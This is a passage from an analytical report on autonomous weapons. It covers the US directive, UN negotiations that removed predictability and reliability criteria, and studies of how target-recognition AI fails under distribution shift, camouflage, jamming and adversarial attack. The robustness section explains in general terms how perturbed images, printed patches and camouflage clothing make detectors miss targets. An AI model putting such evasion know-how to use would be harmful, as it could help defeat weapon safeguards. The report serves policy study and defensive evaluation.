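Its central rule is that designers must leave the people who command and operate a weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The department has never specified what level is appropriate. American diplomats have explained that it depends on the weapon, the target and the setting, and that a person can exercise judgment in deciding to use a weapon without approving each engagement. On that reading, the commander who sends out weapon B, the munition that hunts radars, exercises judgment by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of radar. A commander could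 make the same claim about weapon C. The rule doesn't ban any class of weapon, nor does it require a human to approve every shot, as some news reports suggest.

The testing rules are more concrete. Developers have to show that:

- the weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures;
- it completes its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks the operator for further input;
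- it is robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

Engineers must also test again after they change the software, to make sure critical safety features still work. This would apply to the air force in the European Defence Agency's example, which wanted to retrain its recognition software overnight. The directive gives more weight to enemy deception than the European white paper, since it makes countermeasures part of the test. But it shares the white paper's main weakness of not specifying how many mistakes are acceptable.

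Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the plans or test results satisfy the rules above and that lawyers have examined the weapon.

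Weapon A would normally not need this review, because the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or overwhelming attacks and target objects, not people. Weapons B and C would need it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Such cases are common in wartime, when mistakes are also most likely to kill people.

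These rules may not last. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the department 90 days to update the directive, and by late September the government had not published a new version, according to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. It relays a *Washington Post* finding that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble those that American diplomats helped to remove from the UN text, including the reliance on human judgment to check weapons. The diplomats may have wanted to keep the UN text from constraining the department while it rewrote its own rules, although nobody in the reports gives this reason.

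### How the four criteria entered and left the UN drafts

As chair of the Group, In den Bosch worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised between and during sessions. Within about a year, the four criteria were removed from this text, restored and then criticized again.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) quotes the clause from an earlier draft, under which states were to ensure that the effects of the weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The clause was probably still in the draft of 12 May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the drafts and shows that the later revisions, in September, dealt only with Box I, which defines the weapons.

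The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 no longer contained it. Instead, states were to ensure that those responsible for a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects. States were to do this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon could undertake by itself.

The new wording keeps much of the meaning of predictability and usefully adds practical ways to achieve it. A navy or an army could apply all four limits to A and B without much difficulty. Less remains of traceability and explainability. The December draft required states to have effective ways of investigating incidents that might break humanitarian law. Investigators would need records to do this, but the draft did not require states to build weapons that keep them. It also did not require that a weapon's users be able to get a reason for its choice of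 target.

In den Bosch presented the changes at an online consultation on 28 January 2026, described in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). He said that he had streamlined this part of the text to avoid duplication and had separated legal obligations from ethical ones, so the deletion may have been merely editorial. Some participants still asked him to restore the missing language. Human Rights Watch argued that human control over force isn't meaningful without these qualities. In March the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots made a similar request and suggested putting the words beside the clause on testing if they were not restored to their original place.

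The request succeeded for a time. UNODA lists another rolling text on 5 June and a draft final report on 7 July, and the July draft contained all four criteria in paragraph 39(c). In a working paper for the August session, the ICRC (2026) described them as requirements for the "operation and functioning" of the weapons, whereas the earlier clause had applied them to the weapons' effects. The new wording demands more. A commander can explain the effect of weapon B fairly easily, by saying that it destroyed a radar that was transmitting. Explaining its functioning means saying why the software matched that radar's signal to a particular entry in its library.

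Paragraph 39 of the revised draft of 3 September still demanded predictability and other qualities.

### The last day of the talks

The Group finished on Friday 4 September. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a Reuters report from that day, cited two diplomatic sources who said most countries supported the draft but the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the US position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States had formally approached at least six governments to win their backing.

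Three weeks later the *Washington Post* published a fuller account, based on three people familiar with the closed talks and on documents it had seen. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises it. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. They removed the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and a provision that would have required humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations, and 谭 adds that the smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The American and Russian foreign ministries did not answer the newspaper's questions.

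The main claims rest on anonymous sources, but governments confirmed parts of the story in public. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Austria's complaint that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. Neither country named the United States or Russia. The United States called the outcome a collective success.

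The three reported deletions weaken the standard in different ways. A requirement for reliability would not have ruled out any weapon that works. The clause on human review could have been much stricter, depending on what it meant. If it required a person to check each target before the attack, no autonomous weapon could comply, and the crew of weapon A would have to examine a missile in the few seconds before it hit them. If it only required a person to approve the type of target and the area beforehand, A and B could comply easily. A government that wants to keep its ship defences had a fair reason to object to the stricter reading, but that reason does not apply to "reliable".

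### Reasons for and against writing the criteria down

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its case for the criteria on existing humanitarian law, which forbids indiscriminate attacks and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Paragraph 32 of the July draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC argued that this paragraph and the four criteria together put the existing prohibition into practice. Without the criteria, commanders still must not use a weapon with unforeseeable effects, but they have less guidance in the text on which weapons those are.

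The opponents also appeal to existing law. Le Poidevin reports that the United States prefers something closer to guidelines because humanitarian law already provides a framework for the conduct of war, and that Russia, India and Turkey support this position. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new limits or bans. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

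Turkey made the most careful statement of this position on the last afternoon of the talks, in a session that the United Nations transcribed. It accepted the word "must" in several paragraphs only as a description of duties that each state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it also refused to treat the text as proof of customary law that would bind it anyway. A government in that position risks other states or a court one day treating an adjective such as "predictable" as a legal test it never accepted, and nobody has agreed how predictable a weapon has to be.

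That worry about drafting is reasonable, and the obvious remedy is to add a definition or a sentence stating that the criteria create no new duties. Turkey's statement secured roughly that for the paragraphs it covered. The argument that existing law is enough is weaker than its supporters claim. If the law already requires weapons to have foreseeable effects, writing "predictable" into a non-binding report adds hardly any burden, and if it does not, existing law has a gap. In either case, governments that promise reliability in their own AI principles cannot easily call it a meaningless standard.

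None of the main opponents claimed in their statements that their weapons could not meet the criteria. The deletion is therefore poor evidence about whether the weapons could meet them. It shows that two powerful states didn't want to be held to these words in an international text, which could be true whether their weapons are good, bad or untested.

### What the final report kept

The final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, contains the definition of an autonomous weapon and a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. According to In den Bosch's summary at the preparatory meeting, the elements affirm that humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and rules, and require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. They also include measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The risk measures are based on a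 requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

His summary does not name the four criteria. The requirement of understanding is the closest to them, and it has some value, because someone who understands the anticipated effects of weapon B in a valley full of civilian transmitters can better judge whether to launch it there. But a person can understand that a weapon is unreliable. This requirement would require a commander to know the failure rate, and the deleted words would also have required a government to address it.

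Paragraph 32 was still among the "must" provisions that Turkey listed a few hours before the Group adopted the report. If it wasn't changed before adoption, the text still prohibits the use of weapons whose effects their users can't anticipate and limit. That would preserve a minimum requirement of predictability without using the word "predictability".

The report's wording on the human role changed. Drafts up to that summer used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while delegates described the final wording as "control and human judgment", which applies "human" only to judgment. France still read the report as confirming that humans exercise control over these weapons. Italy noted that they may do so "directly or indirectly", and Turkey stated for the record that the phrase does not require constant, direct control.

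France listed other missing topics that experts still need to discuss: legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, the technical details of testing, and how accountability would work in practice. The limits on changing mission parameters seem to have been dropped very late. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during an operation. On the last afternoon, Turkey was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on the same subject. A weapon that changes its own mission can end up operating outside the conditions in which engineers tested it, so this omission may matter more for trustworthiness than the loss of the word "reliable".

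The broad definition could partly offset this by requiring states to review more. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. Aurel Sari notes at EJIL: Talk! that governments might have to review equipment that isn't a weapon if networked sensors and software count as components of one. Sari doubts that the Group clearly intended this.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. That is a fair assessment of a document whose main rules are already law for most countries. The Group recommended that the treaty's parties endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue.

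### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Løvold (2026) followed the negotiations closely in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and the commentary is openly critical, but its account of the wording is specific.

Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, but a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, the important parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on. The text listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".

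Supporters of a treaty gave way in stages during Friday and the early hours of Saturday. The proposed "protocol" first became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption in favour of a protocol. The presumption was then dropped. At around two in the morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind.

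The resulting mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Group of Governmental Experts will resume meetings in 2027 and has until the end of 2028 to draft provisions. According to Jurist, the group will also recommend whether the provisions should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, because the parties put off that decision until the drafting is complete. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

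Both reactions are understandable. The Group's previous mandate was only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, so a mandate to "elaborate an instrument" is a small advance, but it does not restore the four criteria. A state that wants them back has to persuade every other party, including the two that reportedly had "predictable" and "reliable" removed. Any party can also use the consensus rule again in 2028 to stop the text from becoming binding.

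### Positions of the main states

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's coverage of the conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a binding protocol. Support had grown since September 2025, when Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the rolling text. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that more than 70 states accepted the text as a basis for negotiations. These figures measure support for having rules, but not how many of those governments would insist on predictability or traceability.

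At the preparatory meeting in September, the United States wanted the expert talks to continue for several years, with more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how armed forces apply the law. Panama saw little value in repeating the discussions and suggested cutting them to five days a year if the new mandate was no stronger than the old one. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising the technology. China asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate and did not mention a treaty.

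Britain, Japan and South Korea stressed the need to keep broad support, or to keep the major powers in the talks. France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate but was also ready to compromise. They have reason to be cautious, because a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave out many of the armed forces most likely to use these weapons. However, a text that all three accept may not contain much.

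The German debate shows that predictability can remain a requirement even if the UN text omits it. The Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the parliament's research service that does not represent the parliament's own view, treats predictability as one of the criteria for effective human control, along with an understanding of the system and a real ability to intervene. The paper starts from the premise that autonomous weapons do not breach international law as a class. On this approach, an army cannot claim that a commander controls a weapon whose behaviour the commander cannot foresee, so a rule that requires human control also requires predictability.

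Some supporters of a treaty now want to leave the CCW. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people will have to look elsewhere. The UN General Assembly is one possibility, because it decides by majority vote and no state has a veto. South Africa, which wants a treaty, had already warned in September against moving the talks, arguing that competing forums would deepen divisions.

A General Assembly vote would not settle the matter, since Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the United States now opposes even fairly mild ones. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes a resolution that set up three days of talks in 2026 on the military uses of AI. The United States supported a similar resolution in 2024 but voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The US delegation said the resolution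 risked leading towards global governance of military AI.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a more definite plan than most governments. Since 2021 it has asked states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain because of how the weapons are designed or used. The second would cover weapons that target people. In its August paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed that, along with this second ban, other autonomous weapons be limited to targets that are military objectives by nature.

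Of the three example weapons, A and B could remain legal because their targets meet that condition, although their users would have to respect further limits on where, when and for how long the weapons operate. B would break the first ban if someone sent it over a crowded area where nobody could foresee what it would hit. C would be illegal no matter how accurate it became.

The proposal treats predictability as a condition for using any autonomous weapon, but it does not let C qualify by passing a test. One objection is that a drone that recognised fighters better than frightened soldiers do might save civilians. Part of the reply is that a ban on a type of target is easier to apply than a limit on errors that an army measures in secret, and a government can't evade the ban by picking favourable test conditions.

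The December 2025 draft partly adopted this position. It advised states to restrict the use of autonomous weapons to "military objects", which on a natural reading excludes attacks on people. Participants in the January consultation asked for an explicit prohibition instead of a recommendation. They also objected to an exception that let states keep prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch explained that he had taken it from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. One participant replied that he had left out the treaty's reporting and transparency duties, so other states could not check how many of the weapons a government kept or what it did with them.

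## Robustness under changed conditions and enemy interference

The American directive's test against an adaptive enemy measures robustness, which is whether a weapon keeps performing when conditions change or someone tries to deceive it.

Reliability means consistent performance under stated conditions. Suppose a munition finds the right vehicle in 99 of 100 trials on a dry test range, but in only 40 of 100 after a snowfall. It is reliable on the dry range but not robust to snow. People often confuse reliability with robustness. The European Defence Agency, for example, defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour, but the measurements it suggests include performance on unfamiliar data and on inputs deliberately altered to cause errors, both of which test robustness.

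Security means keeping outsiders from reading a system's data, altering its software or putting it out of action. A secure weapon may still not be robust. For example, an enemy may be able to make the weapon miss a truck by laying a printed pattern on the truck's roof, without tampering with the weapon's camera or software.

The type of error a weapon makes also matters. Failing to recognize a tank only makes the attack fail, but mistaking a tractor for a tank can kill a farmer. Many studies of robustness report a single score that covers both kinds of error, or measure only the missed targets, so their results are better evidence of whether a weapon would be useful than of whether it would be safe for civilians.

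### When the battlefield differs from the training data

Most modern target recognition uses neural networks trained on labelled images. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, and increases its reliance on any feature that helps to tell the labels apart. If every picture of a certain tank comes from the same field, the network can learn to identify the tank by features of the field. Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Shortcuts like the field are one reason why a fairly ordinary shift can make a system perform much worse.

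In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured this shortcut in synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from echoes received by a moving aircraft. On MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, a modern network was right 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network on the narrow frame of ground remaining. It was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

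A newer set of images shows 40 civilian vehicle models in different scenes. A network trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, scored 96.8% on other images from those scenes but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Removing the background raised the second score to just 30.8%, so the misleading background accounts for only a small part of the drop. Most of what the network had learned about the vehicles themselves didn't carry over either.

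Accuracy also drops as the viewing angle moves away from those used in training. Networks trained on radar images from a single downward angle scored 83 to 89% at that angle. Across all of Shaya's combinations of training angles, accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

In 2021 the US Air Force disclosed a similar failure. Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental targeting program trained to find a missile in images that one sensor took at an oblique angle. When given images that another sensor took from almost directly above, the program was right perhaps a quarter of the time, yet it reported high confidence in its answers. The program is now old, but the 2026 benchmark results suggest that better networks still have this problem.

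Camouflage is a change in conditions that the enemy causes on purpose. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 kinds. Its mean average precision, a measure out of 100 that combines finding, naming and locating objects, was 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered the score most, followed by netting. These were mostly close-up photographs taken from the ground in which the vehicle stayed clearly visible, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. Detecting camouflaged vehicles from a drone several hundred metres up is harder.

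Bad weather and changes of light can make detectors less accurate even without enemy interference. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) found that simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light cut an aerial car detector's score from 56.2 to 34.2. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested cameras used to detect drones and found that every kind of bad weather lowered performance, mainly because the detectors missed drones rather than because they raised false alarms.

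*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) found that about a third of the total loss in detection performance came with the lightest fog tested, and most of the rest came in light to moderate fog. This matters for anyone who writes limits on a weapon's use, because a tester who tries a system only in clear air and in thick fog would probably underestimate the harm from light fog.

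These are all laboratory studies on small or public sets of images. Armed forces have more data and presumably better models, so 22.8% is not an estimate of a real weapon's accuracy. The size of the drop in accuracy does carry over, however. Models that scored 97% or 99% could still fail almost completely a few kilometres away, and their high scores did not predict this.

### Inputs designed to mislead

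An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. Woo and Lee credit Goodfellow and colleagues with one of the founding explanations of how this works. A simple linear classifier is enough to show the idea.

Suppose a classifier receives an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives it 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "tank" if the total is above zero. The weights, some positive and some negative, have an average magnitude of 0.01, and one picture of a tank scores 0.6.

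An attacker can change every pixel by 0.01, which is far too little for a person to notice. Darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights lowers the score, and doing the reverse raises it. To hide a tank, the attacker lowers the score. Each pixel's change lowers it by an average of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so changing all 10,000 pixels lowers it by 1.0. The tank's score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, and the classifier no longer outputs "tank".

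Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If the weights are about equal in size, random changes typically move the score by only about 0.01, a hundredth of the worst case. Testing a system with random noise therefore reveals little about what an enemy can do to it. Real networks aren't linear, but they respond to small changes enough like linear ones for the attack to work, and an attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate which way to change each pixel.

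Researchers have worked on defences for more than a decade. The most common is adversarial training, which adds such altered images to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models under a standard set of attacks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of object, the most robust model correctly classified 78.8% of normal images and 62.1% of attacked images when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness steps. On CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten categories, the figures were 93.6% and 75.3%, with changes of up to 8 steps. The newest of these models dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

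That is real progress, because an undefended network usually scores close to zero under these attacks. But the defended models' accuracy on normal images was on average 4 to 14 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models of the same design, depending on the benchmark. A weapon with such a defence would therefore make more mistakes when nobody is trying to fool it.

A normal test score also gives little idea of how robust a model is. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists two defended models that each got about 75% of normal ImageNet pictures right. Under the same attack, one got 53.6% right and the other 38.8%.

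An enemy can print an adversarial patch, a pattern that software has optimised to make a detector miss whatever carries it. This doesn't require editing the pixels inside a drone's camera, which an enemy normally can't do. Because the patch doesn't have to be invisible, it can alter its part of the image by any amount.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, taped printed patches to the roofs of cars and filmed them from above. An undefended detector's confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.01, below the usual threshold of 0.50 for reporting a car. With extra training on images of the street where they filmed, confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.38. With their own defence, which blacks out the backgrounds during part of the training and puts random patches on the cars, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.75.

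When camera movement blurred the picture, the defended detector's confidence in cars without any patch dropped to 0.65, while the undefended detector's stayed at 0.92. The defence makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. In a digital test, attackers who knew the defence and optimised their patch against it lowered the defended detector's confidence to 0.62, and to 0.48 with their best variant.

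Attackers also face difficulties. In Woo and Lee's simulations, patches on the ground around the car were the most effective, but once printed they worked less well than patches on its roof, which is always in view. Patches are also less effective against a network whose design differs from the one they were made to fool. An enemy who knows nothing about the weapon's software may need a lot of trial and error, although one who recovers an unexploded munition might get a copy of the software.

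### Why war is a hard case

An enemy who can hide missile batteries under vegetation overnight can also change how its soldiers look. *VFACamou* (2026) describes a way to design clothing that hides soldiers from the detectors on drones. Earlier patterns of this kind were easy for people to spot, so this method also matches the colours to the surroundings. The paper reports much lower detection rates on several detectors. The builders of weapon C, the drone that selects people in a town, should expect opponents to wear something similar.

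The defender's software then needs new data, and data on real targets is scarce. Stein and colleagues had 24 training photographs of each vehicle. For three of the seven vehicles in their camouflage test, they couldn't find enough pictures under multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to work against several kinds of sensor. The shortage is worse for radar, because a vehicle's image also depends on the particular radar. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) considers it infeasible to measure enough real examples. Engineers can simulate them instead, but models trained on simulated images do poorly on real ones. An army also has the fewest pictures of the enemy's newest equipment, which it most wants to recognise.

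Artificial data can still help. Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add camouflage to their training photographs, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 without lowering it on the others. That closes a bit less than half of the gap. The method worked for foliage and netting, which the generator could draw convincingly, but not for multi-spectral camouflage until they tuned the generator on real examples. It therefore requires knowing what the enemy's camouflage looks like, which nobody does on the first day it is used.

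A commander also can't fix the conditions of an attack in advance. Even after the commander chooses the hour and area, smoke may drift in, refugees may arrive, or shelling from the night before may have changed how the streets look from above.

### Autonomy as a protection against jamming

A remotely piloted drone, however, depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. If robustness means that a mission still succeeds when someone interferes, then letting the drone fly the last stretch without its pilot may make the mission more robust.

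The main evidence comes from Ukraine. With terminal guidance, a pilot flies a small drone by video until the target comes into view, then marks it on the screen. Software follows the marked object from frame to frame and steers the drone into it, even if the link to the pilot fails, as it often does close to the ground or near a jammer.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the success rate at around 10 to 20 percent for drones under manual control and 70 to 80 percent for those with autonomous navigation. It adds that the strikes aren't very precise, since Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius". The founder of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells such guidance, similarly claimed to the Kyiv Independent that it raised the success rate from 20 to 80 percent, citing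 preliminary results from one brigade.

These numbers deserve some caution because one comes from a seller, and both may partly reflect differences in crews, targets and jamming. AI-guided drones were also only about 0.5% of Ukraine's purchases at the time, or some 10,000 drones, according to Breaking Defense (2025), although Kyiv wanted to raise the share to half within the year. Still, even half the reported improvement would be large, and it makes sense that a drone that no longer needs its link in the final seconds would hit more often.

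But it is evidence about a different task, following a target the pilot has already chosen. Because the pilot makes that choice, a drone that only follows the target isn't an autonomous weapon by the UN definition. Following an object that a person has just marked is much easier than deciding whether an object is a target. A drone can be very robust to jamming and still be unable to tell a bus from a troop carrier.

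Reports on that harder task are more mixed. CSIS describes software that recognises targets from an average of 1 km in combat and counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye, but adds that the models need continuous updates from the battlefield as the enemy's tricks improve. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged in June 2025 that drones with machine learning could do tasks they had trained for but could not adapt to battlefield conditions without people. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency УНН still reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that the technology could not fully replace the operator. Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that both sides use AI-powered drones and that President Zelenskyy thinks AI may be taking the lead in battlefield decisions by 2027.

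Jamming cuts the link that a person could use to call off an attack. A drone that can continue without the link will hit its target more often, but nobody will be able to stop it if the truck marked as its target turns out to be an ambulance.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to use the weapon only in conditions where tests have shown that it works. If recognition fails in fog, the weapon would not be used in fog. This makes it less useful, since an enemy who knows the limits will move when it is foggy. Limits also help only if somebody can check them at the time. The weapon or its crew can measure the hour, the position and perhaps the visibility, but not whether unfamiliar camouflage is present or whether the streets resemble the training data. The fog results also show that the safe limit may lie much closer to perfect conditions than a commander would like.

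Using several sensors makes deception harder, because a printed patch that fools a camera does nothing to a radar. Suppose a camera and a radar each mistake a tractor for a tank 5% of the time. If the errors are independent and the weapon fires only when both sensors detect a tank, it makes that mistake in 0.25% of cases. But if each sensor finds 90% of real tanks, the two together find only 81%. The extra sensor also makes the weapon heavier and more expensive, which matters a lot for small drones. Assuming independent errors is also optimistic, because a good decoy has the right shape, heat and radar echo, and a tractor in a tank's old position may confuse both sensors for the same reason.

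A weapon can also abstain, or hold fire, when its software is uncertain. This works well only if the software's confidence tracks its accuracy, which it often doesn't. The European Defence Agency lists high confidence in wrong predictions among the risks of military AI, and Simpson's program made wrong predictions with high confidence.

Shaya found a related problem with partial libraries, where a network has reference images at the right angle for most vehicles but not for a few. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the neglected vehicles was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had such images, and the network classified most of their images as vehicles it had in the library. This kind of error is dangerous in a weapon because a civilian vehicle missing from the library could be classified as a military one.

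Engineers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar data, as the European Defence Agency recommends. But a detector strict enough to catch much of this data will also often stop the weapon from attacking real targets. An enemy can then protect a tank by making it look unfamiliar enough to trigger the detector.

Monitoring during operation can catch a failed sensor or a weapon that has left its area, but a successful deception looks like normal operation. Wang and colleagues tried a tool that searches each image for adversarial patches and masks them. In one image with two patched cars, the tool found only one patch, and the detector still missed both cars. The tool probably missed the other patch because attackers smooth their patches to blend in.

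Combining the remedies is better than relying on one, and the European Defence Agency reaches the same conclusion about defences against attacks on AI. However, most of the remedies reduce wrongful attacks by making the weapon attack less often overall. This benefits civilians, but an army under pressure will be tempted to loosen the settings.

### How the three weapons fare

Weapon A, the ship's gun, is in the best position, mostly because of physics. It identifies missiles by speed and course rather than appearance, and a missile that slowed down or turned away to avoid recognition would be much less dangerous. The enemy can still send decoys to waste ammunition, fly very low to hide among the echoes from the waves, or attack with slow drones that don't fit the profile. These drones are a real problem for a gun with narrow settings, but widening the settings to include them also brings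 helicopters and light aircraft into the profile. Within narrow conditions over open sea, with a crew to watch for friendly aircraft, A can plausibly be robust. But if it wrongly holds fire, the ship may be lost, so its crew will want it to fire in doubtful cases.

Weapon B homes in on radars by comparing radio signals with a library, so the results about images apply to it only by analogy. The enemy's easiest defence is to switch the radar off. This makes B miss but also leaves the air defences without radar for a while, so the attacker still gains something. A radar crew can also change its signal to one that is not in the library, in which case little harm follows if B aborts.

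Decoys are more worrying. An enemy can put a cheap transmitter that imitates a military radar on the roof of a clinic, and B's receiver cannot detect the clinic. A second sensor, such as a camera, would help but would make B heavier and more expensive. Using B only in areas without civilians would also help. B can therefore be robust enough in a desert or at sea, but over a city its robustness depends on the enemy choosing not to place decoys on civilian buildings.

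Weapon C has almost none of these advantages. It relies on features such as clothing, weapons and behaviour, which fighters can change in minutes without any military disadvantage, unlike a missile's speed. They can dress as civilians to avoid attack, but civilians can't protect themselves in the same way because they don't know which combination of clothing, objects and movements the software associates with fighters. Moving to a new town also changes the scene, and that kind of change reduced the score of Shaya's network from 96.8% to 22.8%.

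Narrowing C's operating conditions would not make it robust either, because a town where only fighters remain is rare and hard to verify from the air. Requiring near-certainty before each attack might, but only if C's confidence scores stay reliable in places it was not trained on and against people who are trying to make it fail. None of the 2026 detector studies measured how often software confuses a civilian with a fighter, which is the error that matters most here. Current public evidence gives no good reason to consider C robust, and several reasons to expect that it would fail without its users noticing.

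## Reliability and predictability, and how to demonstrate them

A weapon can also fail in good weather with nobody interfering, which is a reliability problem. Predictability is different because it depends on what the weapon's users know as well as on the weapon itself.

Weapon B, the munition that hunts radars, could be reliable without being predictable. Suppose it dives into a radar of the right type in 98 of 100 trials. A commander who sends it into a valley with six such radars can expect a hit, but doesn't know which one it will find first or whether a family lives beside it. The law requires a judgement about this particular attack, and a success rate averaged over many attacks is not enough to make one.

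A weapon that fails predictably is usually less dangerous than one that fails unpredictably. If a gun's shells always land 50 metres short, the crew can aim further or decide not to use the gun.

Software that always gives the same answer to the same input can still be unpredictable in use. The European Defence Agency defines repeatability as the precision of measurements repeated within a short time by the same operator, in the same place and with the same equipment. Most image classifiers would have high repeatability in a laboratory. In the field, no two images are identical, and a slightly different angle can change the classifier's answer for reasons the operator can't see.

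Testing predictability therefore has to involve the users. Testers could describe 200 situations to trained operators, ask what the weapon will do in each, and then run the weapon to see how often the operators were right. Well-calibrated confidence scores would also help. When calibrated software reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. The European Defence Agency lists the quality of these scores as a measure of reliability, but they are at least as useful for predictability, because users can tell from them which answers to doubt.

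### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a weapon passes n trials without a failure. It may be perfect, or the testers may have been lucky. If it fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit for p at the value where this chance falls to 5%. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

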